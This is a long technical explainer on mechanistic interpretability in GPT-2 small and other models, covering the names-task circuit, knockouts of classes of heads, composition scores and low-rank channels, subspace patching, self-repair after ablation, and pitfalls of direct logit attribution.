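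Wang and colleagues also built a smaller circuit with only two induction heads and two duplicate-token heads, and without the negative or backup name movers. Its average logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, closer than the 26-head circuit's. But when they removed whole classes of heads from both, the smaller circuit did much worse than the full model. So a good average score doesn't show that the omitted heads are unimportant. The smaller circuit may match the model partly because it leaves out heads with opposing effects.

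### Indirect on one task and direct on another

Heads 5.5 and 6.9 act indirectly in the names task, but on repeated random text they contribute directly to the next-token prediction. Wang and colleagues projected each head's output onto the unembedding direction of the token that had come next the first time, and both heads were among the 20 that contributed most. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* measured 5.5's direct logit attribution to the correct next token during induction and found that it stayed fairly constant as the matching stretch grew longer.

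A head is therefore "indirect" only with respect to a particular prediction, and the same output can have both direct and indirect effects. If head 5.5, at the second "John", attends to "went" and copies it, its output directly affects the prediction at S2 by raising the score of "went" as the next token. That output affects the prediction at END, four tokens later, only if a later head carries it there.

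Wang and colleagues left open how an induction head's output comes to serve as a pointer. Ordinary copying may be part of the answer. In all 15 templates, the token after the repeated name is "and" if that name comes first in the opening clause, and a verb such as "went" or "had" if it comes second. An induction head that copied the token it attended to would therefore write something different in the two cases, and the S-inhibition heads could use that difference alone to identify the name to avoid. Copying would also help explain why replacing "and" with another word does so much damage. No experiment has yet distinguished this explanation from one in which the heads copy a position.

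Other heads in the circuit have more than one use too. On repeated random tokens, most of the name movers and backup name movers raised the score of the token that had followed the current one earlier, while the negative name movers lowered it. The sparse autoencoder study inspected the ten features most associated with each head in GPT-2 small and found only 14 heads whose features all seemed closely related. It estimates that about 90% of the heads do at least two tasks. This sorting relies on human judgement, but the researchers confirmed one case without the autoencoder. Head 10.2, a backup name mover, mattered more than any other head in its layer both for copying digits and for completing web addresses.

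### Removing a whole class of heads

Path patching measures individual connections. To see how much the task depends on each class of heads, we can use a set of knockouts that Wang and colleagues ran while checking that every head in their circuit was necessary. They ran these inside the isolated circuit, not the full model. That is, they kept the 26 heads at the positions where each plays its role, and replaced all other head outputs with their averages on three-name sentences. The MLPs stayed in place. Then they replaced the outputs of a whole class in the same way:

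| Class removed | Heads | Logit difference left |
|---|---|---|
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | 0.24 |
| Duplicate-token, including the fuzzy head | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | 0.60 |
| Induction, including the fuzzy heads | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | 0.97 |
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | 1.31 |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | 2.11 |

The intact circuit should have a logit difference of about 3.1, because Wang and colleagues report that it falls 0.46 short of the full model's 3.56. But their list of knockout results starts at 2.62 with no heads removed. With either baseline, removing the S-inhibition heads reduces the logit difference more (by over 90%) than removing the previous-token heads does (by at least half).

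The three name movers have the largest direct effects on the right answer, but removing them does the least damage of any class here because backup heads take over much of their function. Removing the S-inhibition heads does the most damage, although they have almost no direct effect. Both branches of the circuit pass through them, so nothing earlier in the circuit can make up for their loss.

Removing the duplicate-token heads leaves the induction branch intact, and vice versa, but neither branch does well alone. The two removals lower the circuit's score of 2.62 by 2.02 and 1.65. These drops total 3.67, which is more than the full score, so the branches can't be making independent contributions that add up. One likely reason is that the fuzzy heads affect how much attention S2 receives while other heads supply the information there, so the two influences multiply. The replacement values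 may also contribute, because a duplicate-token head's average output on three-name sentences is what it writes when no name has repeated. That output could act as evidence against a repetition rather than as a neutral value.

The logit difference is 1.31 without the previous-token heads and 0.97 without the induction heads. These figures should be equal if the induction heads could do nothing without the previous-token heads, so the induction heads seem to keep a little of their influence after losing their usual input, perhaps because the fuzzy heads don't attend only to S1+1.

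In the same experiments, leaving only head 0.1 in place among the duplicate-token heads gave a logit difference of 1.90. Leaving only the fuzzy head 0.10 gave 1.66, and leaving only 3.0 gave 1.05. Head 0.10 restored more performance than 3.0 did, even though path patching had picked out 3.0 for the main route through values. We shouldn't read the 0.60 in the table as a measure of that route alone.

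In the induction class, keeping only head 5.5 left a logit difference of 2.12, and keeping only 6.9 left 1.46. For the fuzzy induction heads, Wang and colleagues first removed the negative name movers, which raised the logit difference to 4.07. Also removing 5.9 lowered it to 3.33, while removing 5.8 instead lowered it to 3.83. Among the previous-token heads, 4.11 did more on its own, leaving 2.28 compared with 1.75 for 2.2.

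Heads outside the circuit could in principle compensate for a missing class in the full model. Wang and colleagues found that removing any one class had a similar effect on the circuit and on the full model, which makes the ranking more credible. However, they also found mixed sets of heads from several classes whose removal affected the circuit and the full model very differently.

The exact values depend on the method. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, retested the whole circuit and found that its score changed substantially with seemingly minor choices. The score was lower when they replaced outputs with those from a single three-name sentence instead of an average over such sentences. It was also lower when they ablated heads at every position instead of only outside their assigned positions. The score rose steadily with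 the number of three-name sentences in the average, so a difference in that number might explain the gap between 3.1 and 2.62. They didn't test removing individual classes, so their results don't show how much the order in the table would change.

Miller and colleagues also point out that the circuit is a claim about connections, whereas the original evaluation removes whole heads. The class knockouts also remove whole heads. They show that the duplicate-token heads matter a great deal, but only the path patching shows that their output reaches the answer through the S-inhibition heads' values.

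### Checks that the attention patterns can't replace

Most of the evidence about what the early heads do in general comes from where they attend. Wang and colleagues list several checks that they omitted for lack of time. For the duplicate-token heads, they would have wanted to combine the QK matrix with the token embeddings and test whether it gives high scores to identical tokens. For a first-layer head, this means checking that the diagonal entries of

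$$W_E^T\, W^{\text{dup}}_{QK}\, W_E$$

are large compared with the others. They would also have examined the OV matrix to see whether it copies position embeddings, as the pointer explanation requires. For the induction heads, they omitted the detailed weight analysis that Elhage and colleagues had carried out on a two-layer model, which would test both the copying and the K-composition with previous-token heads.

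They also couldn't explain why the S-inhibition heads attend to S2. The fuzzy heads influence this attention through the keys at S2, but a search found no heads with a significant effect on the queries at END.

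## What do these heads write, and can the message be traced in the weights?

Path patching shows that the S-inhibition heads affect the name movers' queries. But it swaps a head's whole output, a vector of 768 numbers in GPT-2 small, so it doesn't show which part of that vector the name movers use. One proposal is that two heads communicate through a low-rank channel, a few directions in the residual stream that the earlier head writes to and the later head reads from. If so, researchers should be able to find the connection in the two heads' weight matrices.

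### Why whole-head scores can miss a narrow channel

A singular value decomposition splits a matrix into simple components. A head in GPT-2 small has an OV matrix with 64 of them:

$$W_{OV} = \sum_{k=0}^{63} s_k\, a_k\, b_k^T.$$

Component $k$ measures how far the head's input points along the unit vector $b_k$, multiplies the result by $s_k$, and writes it along the unit vector $a_k$. The $a_k$ are perpendicular to one another, and so are the $b_k$. The QK matrix splits in the same way, and each of its components pairs one direction in the query-side input with one in the key-side input.

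The composition score from Elhage and colleagues compares whole matrices. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, shows that its square is a weighted average over pairs of components. (This is Richard Zhe Wang, not the first author of *Interpretability in the Wild*.)

$$C^2 = \sum_{k,l} p_k\, q_l \cos^2\theta_{kl}$$

Here $q_l$ is component $l$'s share of the earlier head's total squared singular values, $p_k$ is component $k$'s share for the reading matrix, and $\theta_{kl}$ is the angle between the direction $l$ writes and the direction $k$ reads. If the two heads are oriented at random, $C^2$ averages exactly $1/d$, where $d$ is the length of the residual stream vector. In GPT-2 small, this makes $C$ about 0.036.

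Suppose two heads each spread their weight evenly over 64 directions. One direction that the earlier head writes along exactly matches one that the later head reads along, and the others are oriented at random. This match raises the score for the whole heads only from 0.036 to 0.039. But if we score the earlier head's components separately, the matching one gets 0.125 and the other 63 stay near 0.036.

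### Splitting the head that writes

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, found that whole-head scores were mostly noise in GPT-2 small. Pairs of heads that earlier experiments had shown to interact did not reliably score higher than random pairs. They therefore scored components, starting with the S-inhibition heads and name mover 9.9:

1. Split an S-inhibition head's OV matrix into its 64 components.
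2. Calculate the composition score between each component and head 9.9's QK matrix.
3. Set the singular value of one component to zero, rebuild the head's weights, and run the model on the names task.
4. Measure how much more head 9.9 attends to the correct name than to the first mention of the repeated name.

Each S-inhibition head had one or two components with unusually high scores. In head 8.6, component 2 (counting from zero) scored five standard deviations above the average. Removing the highest-scoring component from a single head reduced the attention difference in step 4 by 7–14%, except in head 7.3, where the effect was weak.

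The effects are small, but each edit leaves the other S-inhibition heads intact. In a stronger test, Merullo and colleagues kept one component in each head and removed the rest. The attention difference fell from about 0.7 in the intact model to about 0.3 when they kept the components that scored highest with head 9.9, and to 0.04 when they kept each head's largest component. So the direction a head writes along most strongly isn't necessarily the one that matters for the name mover's attention.

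To learn what such a direction means, they replaced head 8.10's entire output with a multiple of one component's direction. On 200 sentences, half with the correct name first, multiples of one sign made head 9.9 avoid the first name, and multiples of the opposite sign made it avoid the second. The replacement contained no information from the sentence, so this component carries a position signal. The best assignment in *MIB* gave head 8.10 the token signal, so this head probably contributes to both signals.

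The channel from duplicate-token head 3.0 to the S-inhibition heads has two dimensions. On random tokens with some repeats inserted, these dimensions separated the repeated tokens from the others fairly well. Adding a vector in this plane to the residual stream at one of the names, just before the S-inhibition heads, also changed which of the names head 9.9 avoided.

No component stood out between previous-token head 4.11 and induction head 5.5, plausibly because an induction head has to match the identity of the preceding token. Distinguishing thousands of tokens may take many dimensions, whereas one dimension is enough to distinguish "first name" from "second name".

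Component scores can also suggest connections that nobody has tested. Component 0 of head 8.3 had the highest score with head 9.9 of any component in the model, but removing it changed the attention difference on the names task by less than 0.01. On other text, head 8.3 seems to attend to words that could plausibly come next. When the text ended in a verb, it gave about 35% of its attention to an earlier noun that suited the verb, such as "book" after "reading", and about 5% to one that didn't. Adding component 0's direction to the residual stream raised head 9.9's attention to head 8.3's preferred token from 9% to 12% on average, but the effect was inconsistent. The score helped identify a head worth studying, but the team had to run the model to learn anything about the head's function.

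### How much can a narrow channel carry?

One dimension is enough to choose between two names, but choosing from a longer list takes more dimensions. Merullo and colleagues tested this with prompts that list several objects to buy and then repeat all but one, so the model has to supply the missing object. Scaling a single component could move head 9.9's attention to the first or last object, but not reliably to those in between.

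They then varied three S-inhibition components together. Head 9.9 attended to different objects in different regions of this three-dimensional space, with one wedge-shaped region for each place in the list. At around nine or ten objects, the wedges became small and began to break up, which may help explain why the model does worse on longer lists.

Moving the components into the region for the correct object raised accuracy from 64% to 86% with three objects. With eight objects, accuracy reached about 51%, similar to the unmodified model's accuracy with four. The researchers used the position of the correct answer to choose the region, so the model didn't have to work out which object was missing. The gains show that the channel can control which object the model retrieves, and that the model doesn't always use the channel well.

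### Starting from the head that reads

A score based only on weights doesn't show which directions a head uses on a particular sentence. Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, address this by splitting the later head's QK matrix and applying the components to the actual residual stream. With $W_{QK} = \sum_k \sigma_k u_k v_k^T$, the score between positions $i$ and $j$ is a sum of 64 terms (they also include the head's bias terms, which we leave out here):

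$$x_i^T W_{QK}\, x_j = \sum_{k=0}^{63} \sigma_k\,(x_i^T u_k)(v_k^T x_j).$$

They treat the largest set of terms whose sum is zero or less as noise, and the remaining terms as the signal. If a head had only six terms, 9, 6, 2, 1, −1 and −4, the last four would be noise because they sum to −2. The signal would be 9 and 6, which sum to 15, close to the full score of 13.

The signal usually contained 20 or fewer of the 64 terms, and often only two or three. When S-inhibition head 8.6 gave most of its attention to one token, it consistently used about six. Previous-token head 4.11 mainly used one, while duplicate-token head 3.0 used many, as expected of a head that compares whole tokens. These counts are for the signal that determines where a head attends, so head 4.11's use of mainly one term doesn't conflict with the failure to find a narrow channel in what it writes.

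Small sets are weak evidence by themselves, because the rule lets each negative term cancel positive ones. A head used similar terms across 256 prompts, and different ones when it wasn't attending strongly to any token, which is more informative evidence. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) reports that attention scores in a toy model reduced to a few terms only when at least one relevant pair of features was present. It also reports that in Pythia, on one prompt from the names task, the scores generally depended on fewer terms at the end of training than at the start.

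To trace a connection, Franco and Crovella calculate how much each earlier head wrote along the signal directions at the two positions. They keep the smallest set of heads that accounts for at least 70% of the total contribution, and repeat the process for any of them that gives more than half of its attention to one token. The method needs only one run per prompt and no comparison prompt.

Restricting the analysis to signal directions made a large difference. With all 64 directions, many earlier heads seemed to contribute to name movers 9.9 and 10.0, and the S-inhibition heads didn't stand out. With only the signal directions, head 8.6 stood out for both name movers, and heads 7.3 and 7.9 also stood out for 9.9.

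The most frequent connections traced from the three name movers recovered about 69% of the heads in the original circuit, but about half of the heads found this way were not in that circuit. Some of these extra heads may be false positives, and others may be real parts that the original search missed. For example, head 2.8 attends to the verb "gave" and seems to feed both head 4.11 and head 8.6.

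The trace also led to the name movers' keys, which *Interpretability in the Wild* had set aside. Early heads write features at "Mary" that the name movers use when they attend to it. In head 9.9, the strength of this signal in the keys cleanly separated names from other words. The keys may therefore mark which positions hold names, while the S-inhibition heads' effect on the query determines which name to avoid.

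To test individual connections, Franco and Crovella removed only the part of an earlier head's output that lay in the signal directions, or added that part a second time. Almost every removal reduced the logit difference in favour of the correct name, and adding the signal again increased it. General damage to the model is unlikely to explain the increases. The interventions also barely changed the residual stream, whose vectors before and after usually had a cosine similarity above 0.999.

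The researchers sometimes saw a larger effect when they removed a signal from the residual stream for all later components than when they removed it only from one later head's input. This suggests that several heads read the same signal. The tracing method doesn't follow what MLPs do, so it can miss a message that an MLP rewrites before it reaches a later head.

### A map of every connection

These two methods start from a circuit that researchers already understood. Wang instead scores every possible connection in a model, including those involving individual MLP neurons, the embeddings and the unembedding. Wang uses the composition score, extended to single vectors as well as matrices. For GPT-2 small this gives about 630 million pairs, of which 28,512 are between heads, counting queries, keys and values separately.

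The first step is to compare each score with what random orientation would give. In a randomly initialised GPT-2, only 2% of K-composition scores are more than two standard deviations above chance, and 2% are that far below. In the trained model, 55% are that far above and 34% that far below, so many heads read from directions that particular earlier heads write to less than chance would predict. For V-composition scores, the figures are 25% above and 65% below. V-composition is therefore less common than K-composition by this measure, though it still carries the main signal into the S-inhibition heads.

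Nearly half of the trained model's scores lie well above chance, so that alone doesn't single out a connection. The map keeps only scores that are unusually high compared with others of the same kind across the same number of layers. A statistical correction limits the expected share of false discoveries to 5%. This leaves 1,051 connections between heads, and a standard clustering algorithm sorts the connected heads into five groups of 38, 30, 25, 21 and 19 heads. Each group spans at least eight of the model's 12 layers.

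The 30-head group contains the five strongest induction heads and name movers 9.6 and 9.9. For each of the five induction heads, head 4.11 has the highest key score of any earlier head. The map recovered this connection from whole-head scores, which Merullo and colleagues had found too noisy. The width of the channel may explain the difference, because averaging over all pairs of components dilutes a narrow channel, while a broad one adds to many terms of the average.

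To test the induction group, Wang measured how much better each model predicts a block of 128 random tokens the second time it appears. The table shows how much of the improvement on the second copy disappeared under mean ablation:

| Model | Heads in group | Five best induction heads | Group without them | Whole group | Random heads, same layers | Random heads outside group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
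| GPT-2 small | 30 | 60.8% | 72.9% | 94.7% | 2.9% | 2.4% |
| GPT-2 medium | 47 | 4.7% | 75.4% | 93.4% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| GPT-2 large | 184 | 3.6% | 102.0% | 108.5% | 20.3% | 23.9% |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 32 | 63.7% | 100.5% | 101.3% | 97.1% | 63.5% |
| Pythia-160m | 25 | 60.0% | 92.1% | 86.2% | 27.4% | 6.9% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 443 | 41.3% | 96.9% | 97.1% | 90.5% | 2.9% |

Removing only the five heads whose attention patterns score highest on induction never stops all of the copying, and in GPT-2 medium and large it barely reduces it. Removing the wider group nearly eliminates the copying. The evidence is clearest in GPT-2 small and medium, where removing random heads has little effect.

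The other models provide weaker evidence. In GPT-Neo, removing random heads from the same layers does nearly as much damage as removing the group. The group in Pythia-2.8B contains 443 of the model's 1,024 heads, and half of the heads in its same-layer control came from the group itself. In GPT-2 large, removing the group also raises the loss on ordinary text by 4.8 nats, so the model has lost much more than induction. (A nat is the unit of loss when we use natural logarithms.)

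In GPT-2 small, removing head 4.11 alone eliminates only 1.9% of the improvement, even though it ranks first in the map among the heads feeding the keys of all five induction heads. Removing the group's 24 other non-induction heads eliminates 13.5%. But removing all 25 eliminates 72.9%, so head 4.11 and the other heads seem able to substitute for each other. Either smaller ablation alone would understate how much the induction heads depend on these 25 heads together.

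These ablations remove whole heads, so they are evidence that the group matters for induction, but they don't test the individual connections within it. Wang describes the connections in the map as potential, since two heads may share directions that they never use on ordinary text.

Another problem with the Pythia scores is that these models rotate queries and keys by an amount that depends on position before comparing them. Merullo and colleagues thought this prevented a clean calculation of query and key scores. The map's formula omits the rotation, so it is exact only when a token attends to itself.

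Wang also pooled the map's scores to look for directions that many heads share. From the ten most widely shared, Wang selected the two most closely tied to position rather than token identity. Deleting these two from the residual stream at every layer removed 82–96% of the improvement on repeated tokens in six models.

In GPT-2 small, deleting these directions raised the loss on ordinary text by 1.6 nats, which makes the correct token about five times less probable on average. In the three Pythia models, the loss rose by at least 8.1 nats, a factor of over 3,000. The models clearly depend on these directions, but the damage is so widespread that it is hard to treat them as a channel for induction in particular.

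### Can patching a direction create a pathway?

In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda argue that changing one direction can produce the expected change in the answer by activating a normally dormant pathway. The result is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that the model uses that direction.

To patch along a unit vector $v$, we take the model's activation $x_B$ on prompt B and give it the same component along $v$ as the activation $x_A$ on prompt A:

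$$x_B^{\text{patched}} = x_B + (v^T x_A - v^T x_B)\,v.$$

Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first is 1 on prompt A and −1 on prompt B, but nothing later in the model uses it. Changing the second would change the answer, but it is 0 on both prompts. Patching along either coordinate alone therefore has no effect on the answer. But patching prompt B's activation with prompt A's value along $v = (1,1)/\sqrt{2}$ turns $(-1, 0)$ into $(0, 1)$, which changes the answer. The patch turns a difference in the first coordinate into a change in the second, although the model never uses the two together in this way.

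Something similar happens on the names task. The MLP in layer 8 reads the residual stream after the S-inhibition heads have written the position signal and before the name movers use it. Its 3,072 neurons can therefore vary with that signal, even though the MLP contributes very little to the circuit. Its output matrix has only 768 rows, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the neurons' activity have no effect on the rest of the model. But other combinations of neuron activity, even if rare, could produce an output that affects the name movers as a position signal would.

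Makelov and his coauthors used distributed alignment search, which trains a direction so that patching along it changes the answer as intended. They found a single direction in the MLP that seemed to encode the position of the names, but was misleading. They argue that every MLP between two communicating heads is likely to contain a misleading direction like this. They also found a direction for the same signal in the residual stream, where they consider the illusion less likely, and supported this finding with further experiments on how the model uses that direction.

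### The reply and the checks

One test for the illusion removes the part of $v$ that the MLP's output matrix ignores and patches along what remains. If the effect mostly disappears, the original patch relied on variation that normally never reaches the rest of the model. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that this test can also reject a good direction.

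Their example is a small network that copies its input $x$. Its three hidden values are $(x, 0, x)$ and its output weights are $(0, 2, 1)$, so only the third hidden value contributes to the output. Patching along $(0,0,1)$ from an input of 5 into a run with an input of 1 correctly changes the output from 1 to 5. The component of this direction along the output weights is $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$. Patching along that component changes the output only to 1.8, so under the test, the correct direction would count as illusory.

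However, this result depends on the length of the second vector, which is less than 1. If we rescale it to unit length, as the definition of patching requires, the output is 5 and the correct direction passes. The misleading direction $(1,1,0)/\sqrt{2}$ also passes, because the network has only one output and every direction that affects it leaves the same remainder. So we can't tell from this example whether the test works in a larger model.

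The reply's more general point doesn't depend on that calculation. Real activations vary both in directions that later components use and in directions they ignore, so a direction that accurately represents a feature may include some of both. Wu and colleagues therefore see the MLP result as a fact about the geometry of the model's activations and reject the term "illusion".

They also question using the logit difference to measure success. One patch in the MLP reduced the logit difference by 46.7% on average but changed the predicted name to the intended one in only 4.2% of cases. In their own replication, the best direction in the layer-8 residual stream succeeded in 70% of cases, compared with 4% for the MLP. They would have treated 4% as a failure to find anything, which would have avoided the mistake here. But the 46.7% reduction is still a real effect, and a researcher who looked only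 at the logit difference could easily misread it.

The exchange suggests several practical checks. Researchers can patch the whole component as well as the direction. If patching the direction has a large effect but patching the whole component has almost none, the result is suspicious. They can also report how often the answer changes, along with the average logit difference. If they trained the direction, they should test it on examples that weren't used in training. They can also check that the activation along the direction varies on ordinary prompts and affects the components that read it.

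The inhibition channel does fairly well on these checks. Merullo and colleagues derived its directions from the weights rather than by training for a change in the answer. On ordinary sentences, the S-inhibition heads' outputs along a channel direction had opposite signs depending on which name the model should avoid. When they patched the channel between closely matched sentences, the logit difference fell by 97.5% and the answer changed in 35% of cases.

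A 97.5% reduction leaves the model almost undecided between the names on average. Reversing both signals in the four heads' whole outputs had reduced the logit difference by 189%, from 3.55 to −3.16. The two results come from different sentences, so the comparison is rough, but the narrow channel seems to carry about half of the heads' effect.

Wu and colleagues also found that the position signal is spread across heads. In layer 8, no trained direction within a single head's output changed the answer, and heads 8.6 and 8.10 together changed it in less than 20% of cases. When Merullo's team scaled up a component of head 8.10, that component alone could redirect head 9.9's attention, but at normal strength the heads seem to change the answer only in combination.

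## When does the measured effect mislead?

The usual evidence that a head acts through later heads is a small direct effect and a large total effect. Either measurement can mislead. The total effect depends on how the rest of the model responds to an ablation, and that response may be unlike anything the model does on ordinary text. The direct effect, when measured by direct logit attribution, can include output that later heads cancel.

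### Self-repair

When Wang and colleagues knocked out all three name mover heads in GPT-2 small, the logit difference fell by only 5%. They repeated their path patching on the damaged model, found other heads that now raised the logit of the right name, and called the eight with the largest effects backup name movers. Before the knockout, four of the eight had behaved much like name movers. Of the other four, two had attended equally to both names and copied both, one had favoured the first mention of the subject, and one had seemed to copy the subjects of clauses.

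This compensation, called self-repair, distorts comparisons between heads. Suppose a name mover adds 3 to the logit difference, and backup heads add 2.8 when it is removed. Its total effect is only 0.2. Suppose an S-inhibition head adds nothing directly, but removing it lowers the logit difference by 1 because the name movers and their backups all depend on its signal. Ranked by total effect, the S-inhibition head looks five times as important as the name mover. The S-inhibition head's effect is real, but the name mover's total effect understates the 3 it contributes in the intact model.

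McGrath and colleagues found the same behaviour in their 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model. In their examples, ablating one attention layer made a later one, layer 20, contribute much more to the answer, while the other attention layers hardly changed. Some late MLPs that normally lowered the answer's logit also lowered it less after the ablation. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

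Wang and colleagues guessed that self-repair comes from dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. But DeepMind's Chinchilla model also self-repairs and was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be necessary, although it may still contribute in GPT-2.

The Chinchilla experiments removed whole layers on one kind of prompt. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single heads on general text, using a million tokens for many of their models. They define self-repair as

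$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}},$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the correct token's logit after the ablation, and $\Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$ is the change in the head's own direct contribution. If a head contributes 0.5 and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$.

Self-repair occurred for many heads in later layers, across several model families. The compensation was usually incomplete on average and varied greatly from token to token. On some tokens, it exceeded the head's original contribution, so removing the head improved the prediction. A single correction factor therefore wouldn't work for all total effects.

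If an indirect head has no direct effect, $\Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$ is zero and the formula's "self-repair" is just the total effect, so the formula can't show whether another head has replaced, say, a previous-token head's record of the preceding token. Rushing and Nanda report that previous-token and induction heads don't seem to be self-repaired, but they call this evidence anecdotal and acknowledge that studying only direct effects is a strong limitation of their work. The total effects of indirect heads may therefore also be too low, by an unknown amount.

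### Where the compensation comes from

Part of the compensation in the names task comes from the negative name movers, heads 10.7 and 11.10. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues showed in *Copy Suppression* (2023) that head 10.7 mainly lowers the logit of a token that the model is about to repeat. After "All's fair in love and", for example, earlier components predict "love". Head 10.7 attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely.

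On the names task, the token about to be repeated is the right answer. The name movers raise "Mary", and the negative heads then lower it. When researchers remove the name movers, the negative heads have less to suppress, so their harmful contribution shrinks. McDougall's team measured every later head's contribution to the logit difference before and after the knockout, and the two negative heads accounted for 39% of the total improvement. Backup heads also contributed, but they had no large negative effect beforehand and instead began to raise the right name after the knockout.

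To test what activates the backup heads, Rushing and Nanda gave them the residual stream that the name movers normally read, which removes the output of everything in between. The backup heads began copying names. This suggests that both groups respond to the same signal. It would also explain why backup heads can make up for missing name movers but not for missing S-inhibition heads, which supply much of that signal.

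Individual MLP neurons can also behave like the negative heads, opposing an earlier head's contribution and then opposing it less after an ablation. In over 40% of the cases tested in Llama-7B, a single neuron compensated for at least 10% of head 30.8's direct effect, which is a large share for one of the 11,008 neurons in the final MLP layer. But the neurons responsible differed between prompts, and many others made small changes that partly cancelled out.

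A researcher can account for self-repair by recording every later component's direct contribution before and after an ablation, as McGrath and colleagues did. These measurements show how much of a small total effect is due to compensation and which components compensate. Without them, an automated search may discard a component for its small total effect even though the intact model relies on it.

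### Redundancy

A head's total effect can also be small because other heads already perform the same function in the intact model. For example, removing only previous-token head 4.11 barely affects induction in GPT-2 small, because other heads seem able to substitute for it.

Redundancy can also arise between positions within one head. When two positions contain similar content, lowering the attention score of one shifts its weight to the other, and the head's output hardly changes. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025) call this "attention self-repair" in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*.

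This matters especially for heads that act through keys. The invented induction head from earlier adds 5 times its attention weight to the right logit. If two of its ten positions now hold "ley", each following "urs", the previous-token head marks both, so each has a score of 4 and the other eight have a score of 0.

| Records we remove | Attention to the two "ley" positions | Logit of "ley" | Cost |
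|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.932 | 4.66 | – |
| Either one | 0.874 | 4.37 | 0.29 |
| Both | 0.2 | 1.00 | 3.66 |

The effects of removing each record separately sum to 0.58, while removing both together has an effect of 3.66. A researcher who ablated the previous-token head at one position at a time would conclude that the head hardly matters.

Edin and colleagues looked for such cases in models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. They took the 1% of attention weights that mattered most to the output, and counted a case when all positions with more than 1% of a head's attention had nearly the same influence on the answer. They found cases in every input, between 65 and 1,200 on average, depending on the model and dataset. In these cases, removing the two largest scores together generally had a larger effect than expected from removing each one separately. This result partly follows from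 selecting cases where the positions were interchangeable, but the counts suggest that the problem is common.

The remedy is to remove the head at every position where it may write the same information, along with all the heads that do similar work. Larger ablations also do more general damage, so they need a control that removes the same number of randomly chosen heads from the same layers.

### Ablations that break something else

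Redundancy and self-repair make total effects too small. Ablation can also make them too large, which more directly threatens the claim that a head acts indirectly. If later components rely on a head's average output as a constant, zero ablation can disable them. The head then shows a small direct effect and a large total effect, even if it passes them no information about the prompt.

Whether such a constant counts as part of the mechanism is partly a matter of definition. Miller and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny transformer that other researchers built from a program, so its algorithm is known exactly. At each position, it outputs the proportion of earlier characters that are "x". Its one important attention head reads from the input embeddings but uses only their positional information, which is the same for every input. The connection from the embeddings to this head is necessary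 under zero ablation but not under resample ablation, because replacing its values with those from another input changes nothing.

Earlier researchers tested three automated methods for finding circuits against the circuit identified by zero ablation, and the methods seemed to make mistakes. But the methods used or approximated resample ablation. When Miller's team compared them with the circuit identified by resample ablation, and adapted two of them to test individual connections, all three recovered the circuit perfectly.

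Ablations can also change the logits through the final normalisation. Rushing and Nanda write the effect of ablating a head in the last layer as

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}},$$

where $S$ is the divisor in the intact run and $S'$ the divisor after the ablation. (The formula applies to a model whose last attention layer and last MLP run in parallel, so nothing but the normalisation comes after the head.) Suppose the correct token's logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and the ratio $S/S'$ is 1.02. The first term is $0.02 \times 15 = 0.30$ and the second is $1.02 \times (-0.5) = -0.51$. The logit falls by only 0.21, even though no other component has responded.

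Even if the head had contributed nothing, the logit would rise by 0.30, which could be mistaken for an effect through later heads. Measuring the logit difference reduces this problem because the ratio multiplies a smaller number. A logit difference of 3.56 would rise by only 0.07.

In Pythia-160M, Rushing and Nanda ablated head 11.2 and examined the 2% of tokens where it had contributed most. The ratio was above 1 on 91% of these tokens under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. For another head in the same layer, zero ablation sometimes raised the correct logit even though the head had been helping. They estimate that, across models, the normalisation makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect in many layers, but they treat this as a rough figure because their calculation caps extreme values.

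The recommendation is to avoid zero ablation, hold the normalisation fixed, or use path patching so that fewer parts of the model receive an unnatural input. Mean and resample ablation can still give misleading results, since even a natural output from one head may never occur together with the rest of the activations.

### Output that later heads erase

Direct logit attribution can make an indirect head look direct. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, studied a four-layer model, GELU-4L, in which later heads remove much of what head 0.2 writes. They tracked how much of the head's output $b$ remained in the residual stream $a$ using the projection ratio,

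$$\frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert b \rVert^2}.$$

The ratio was about 1 just after head 0.2 wrote its output and stayed close to 1 through the next layer, but it fell to 0.12 after the attention heads in layer 2. Six of the eight heads in that layer wrote in the opposite direction to head 0.2, and together they typically cancelled about 91% of its output. When the researchers subtracted head 0.2's output from the values of these six heads, the ratio stayed at 0.91, so the six heads respond to head 0.2 through V-composition.

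Direct logit attribution still scores head 0.2 on its full output and gives the erasing heads a score of the opposite sign. On 30 passages from the training data, the erasing heads cancelled, on average, about 61% of head 0.2's apparent contribution to the logit difference between the two most likely tokens.

Janiak and colleagues showed how direct logit attribution can mislead by building four prompts around tokens that head 0.2's output tends to favour. One was "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", which the model completes with "bottom". Direct logit attribution suggests that head 0.2 makes "bottom" more likely relative to "top". But when the researchers gave the head 300 unrelated texts as input instead, its attribution stayed about the same. The head favours "bottom" whatever the input, so it can't be using the prompt to work out the answer. Other heads with high attributions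 on these prompts had much lower attributions in the same test.

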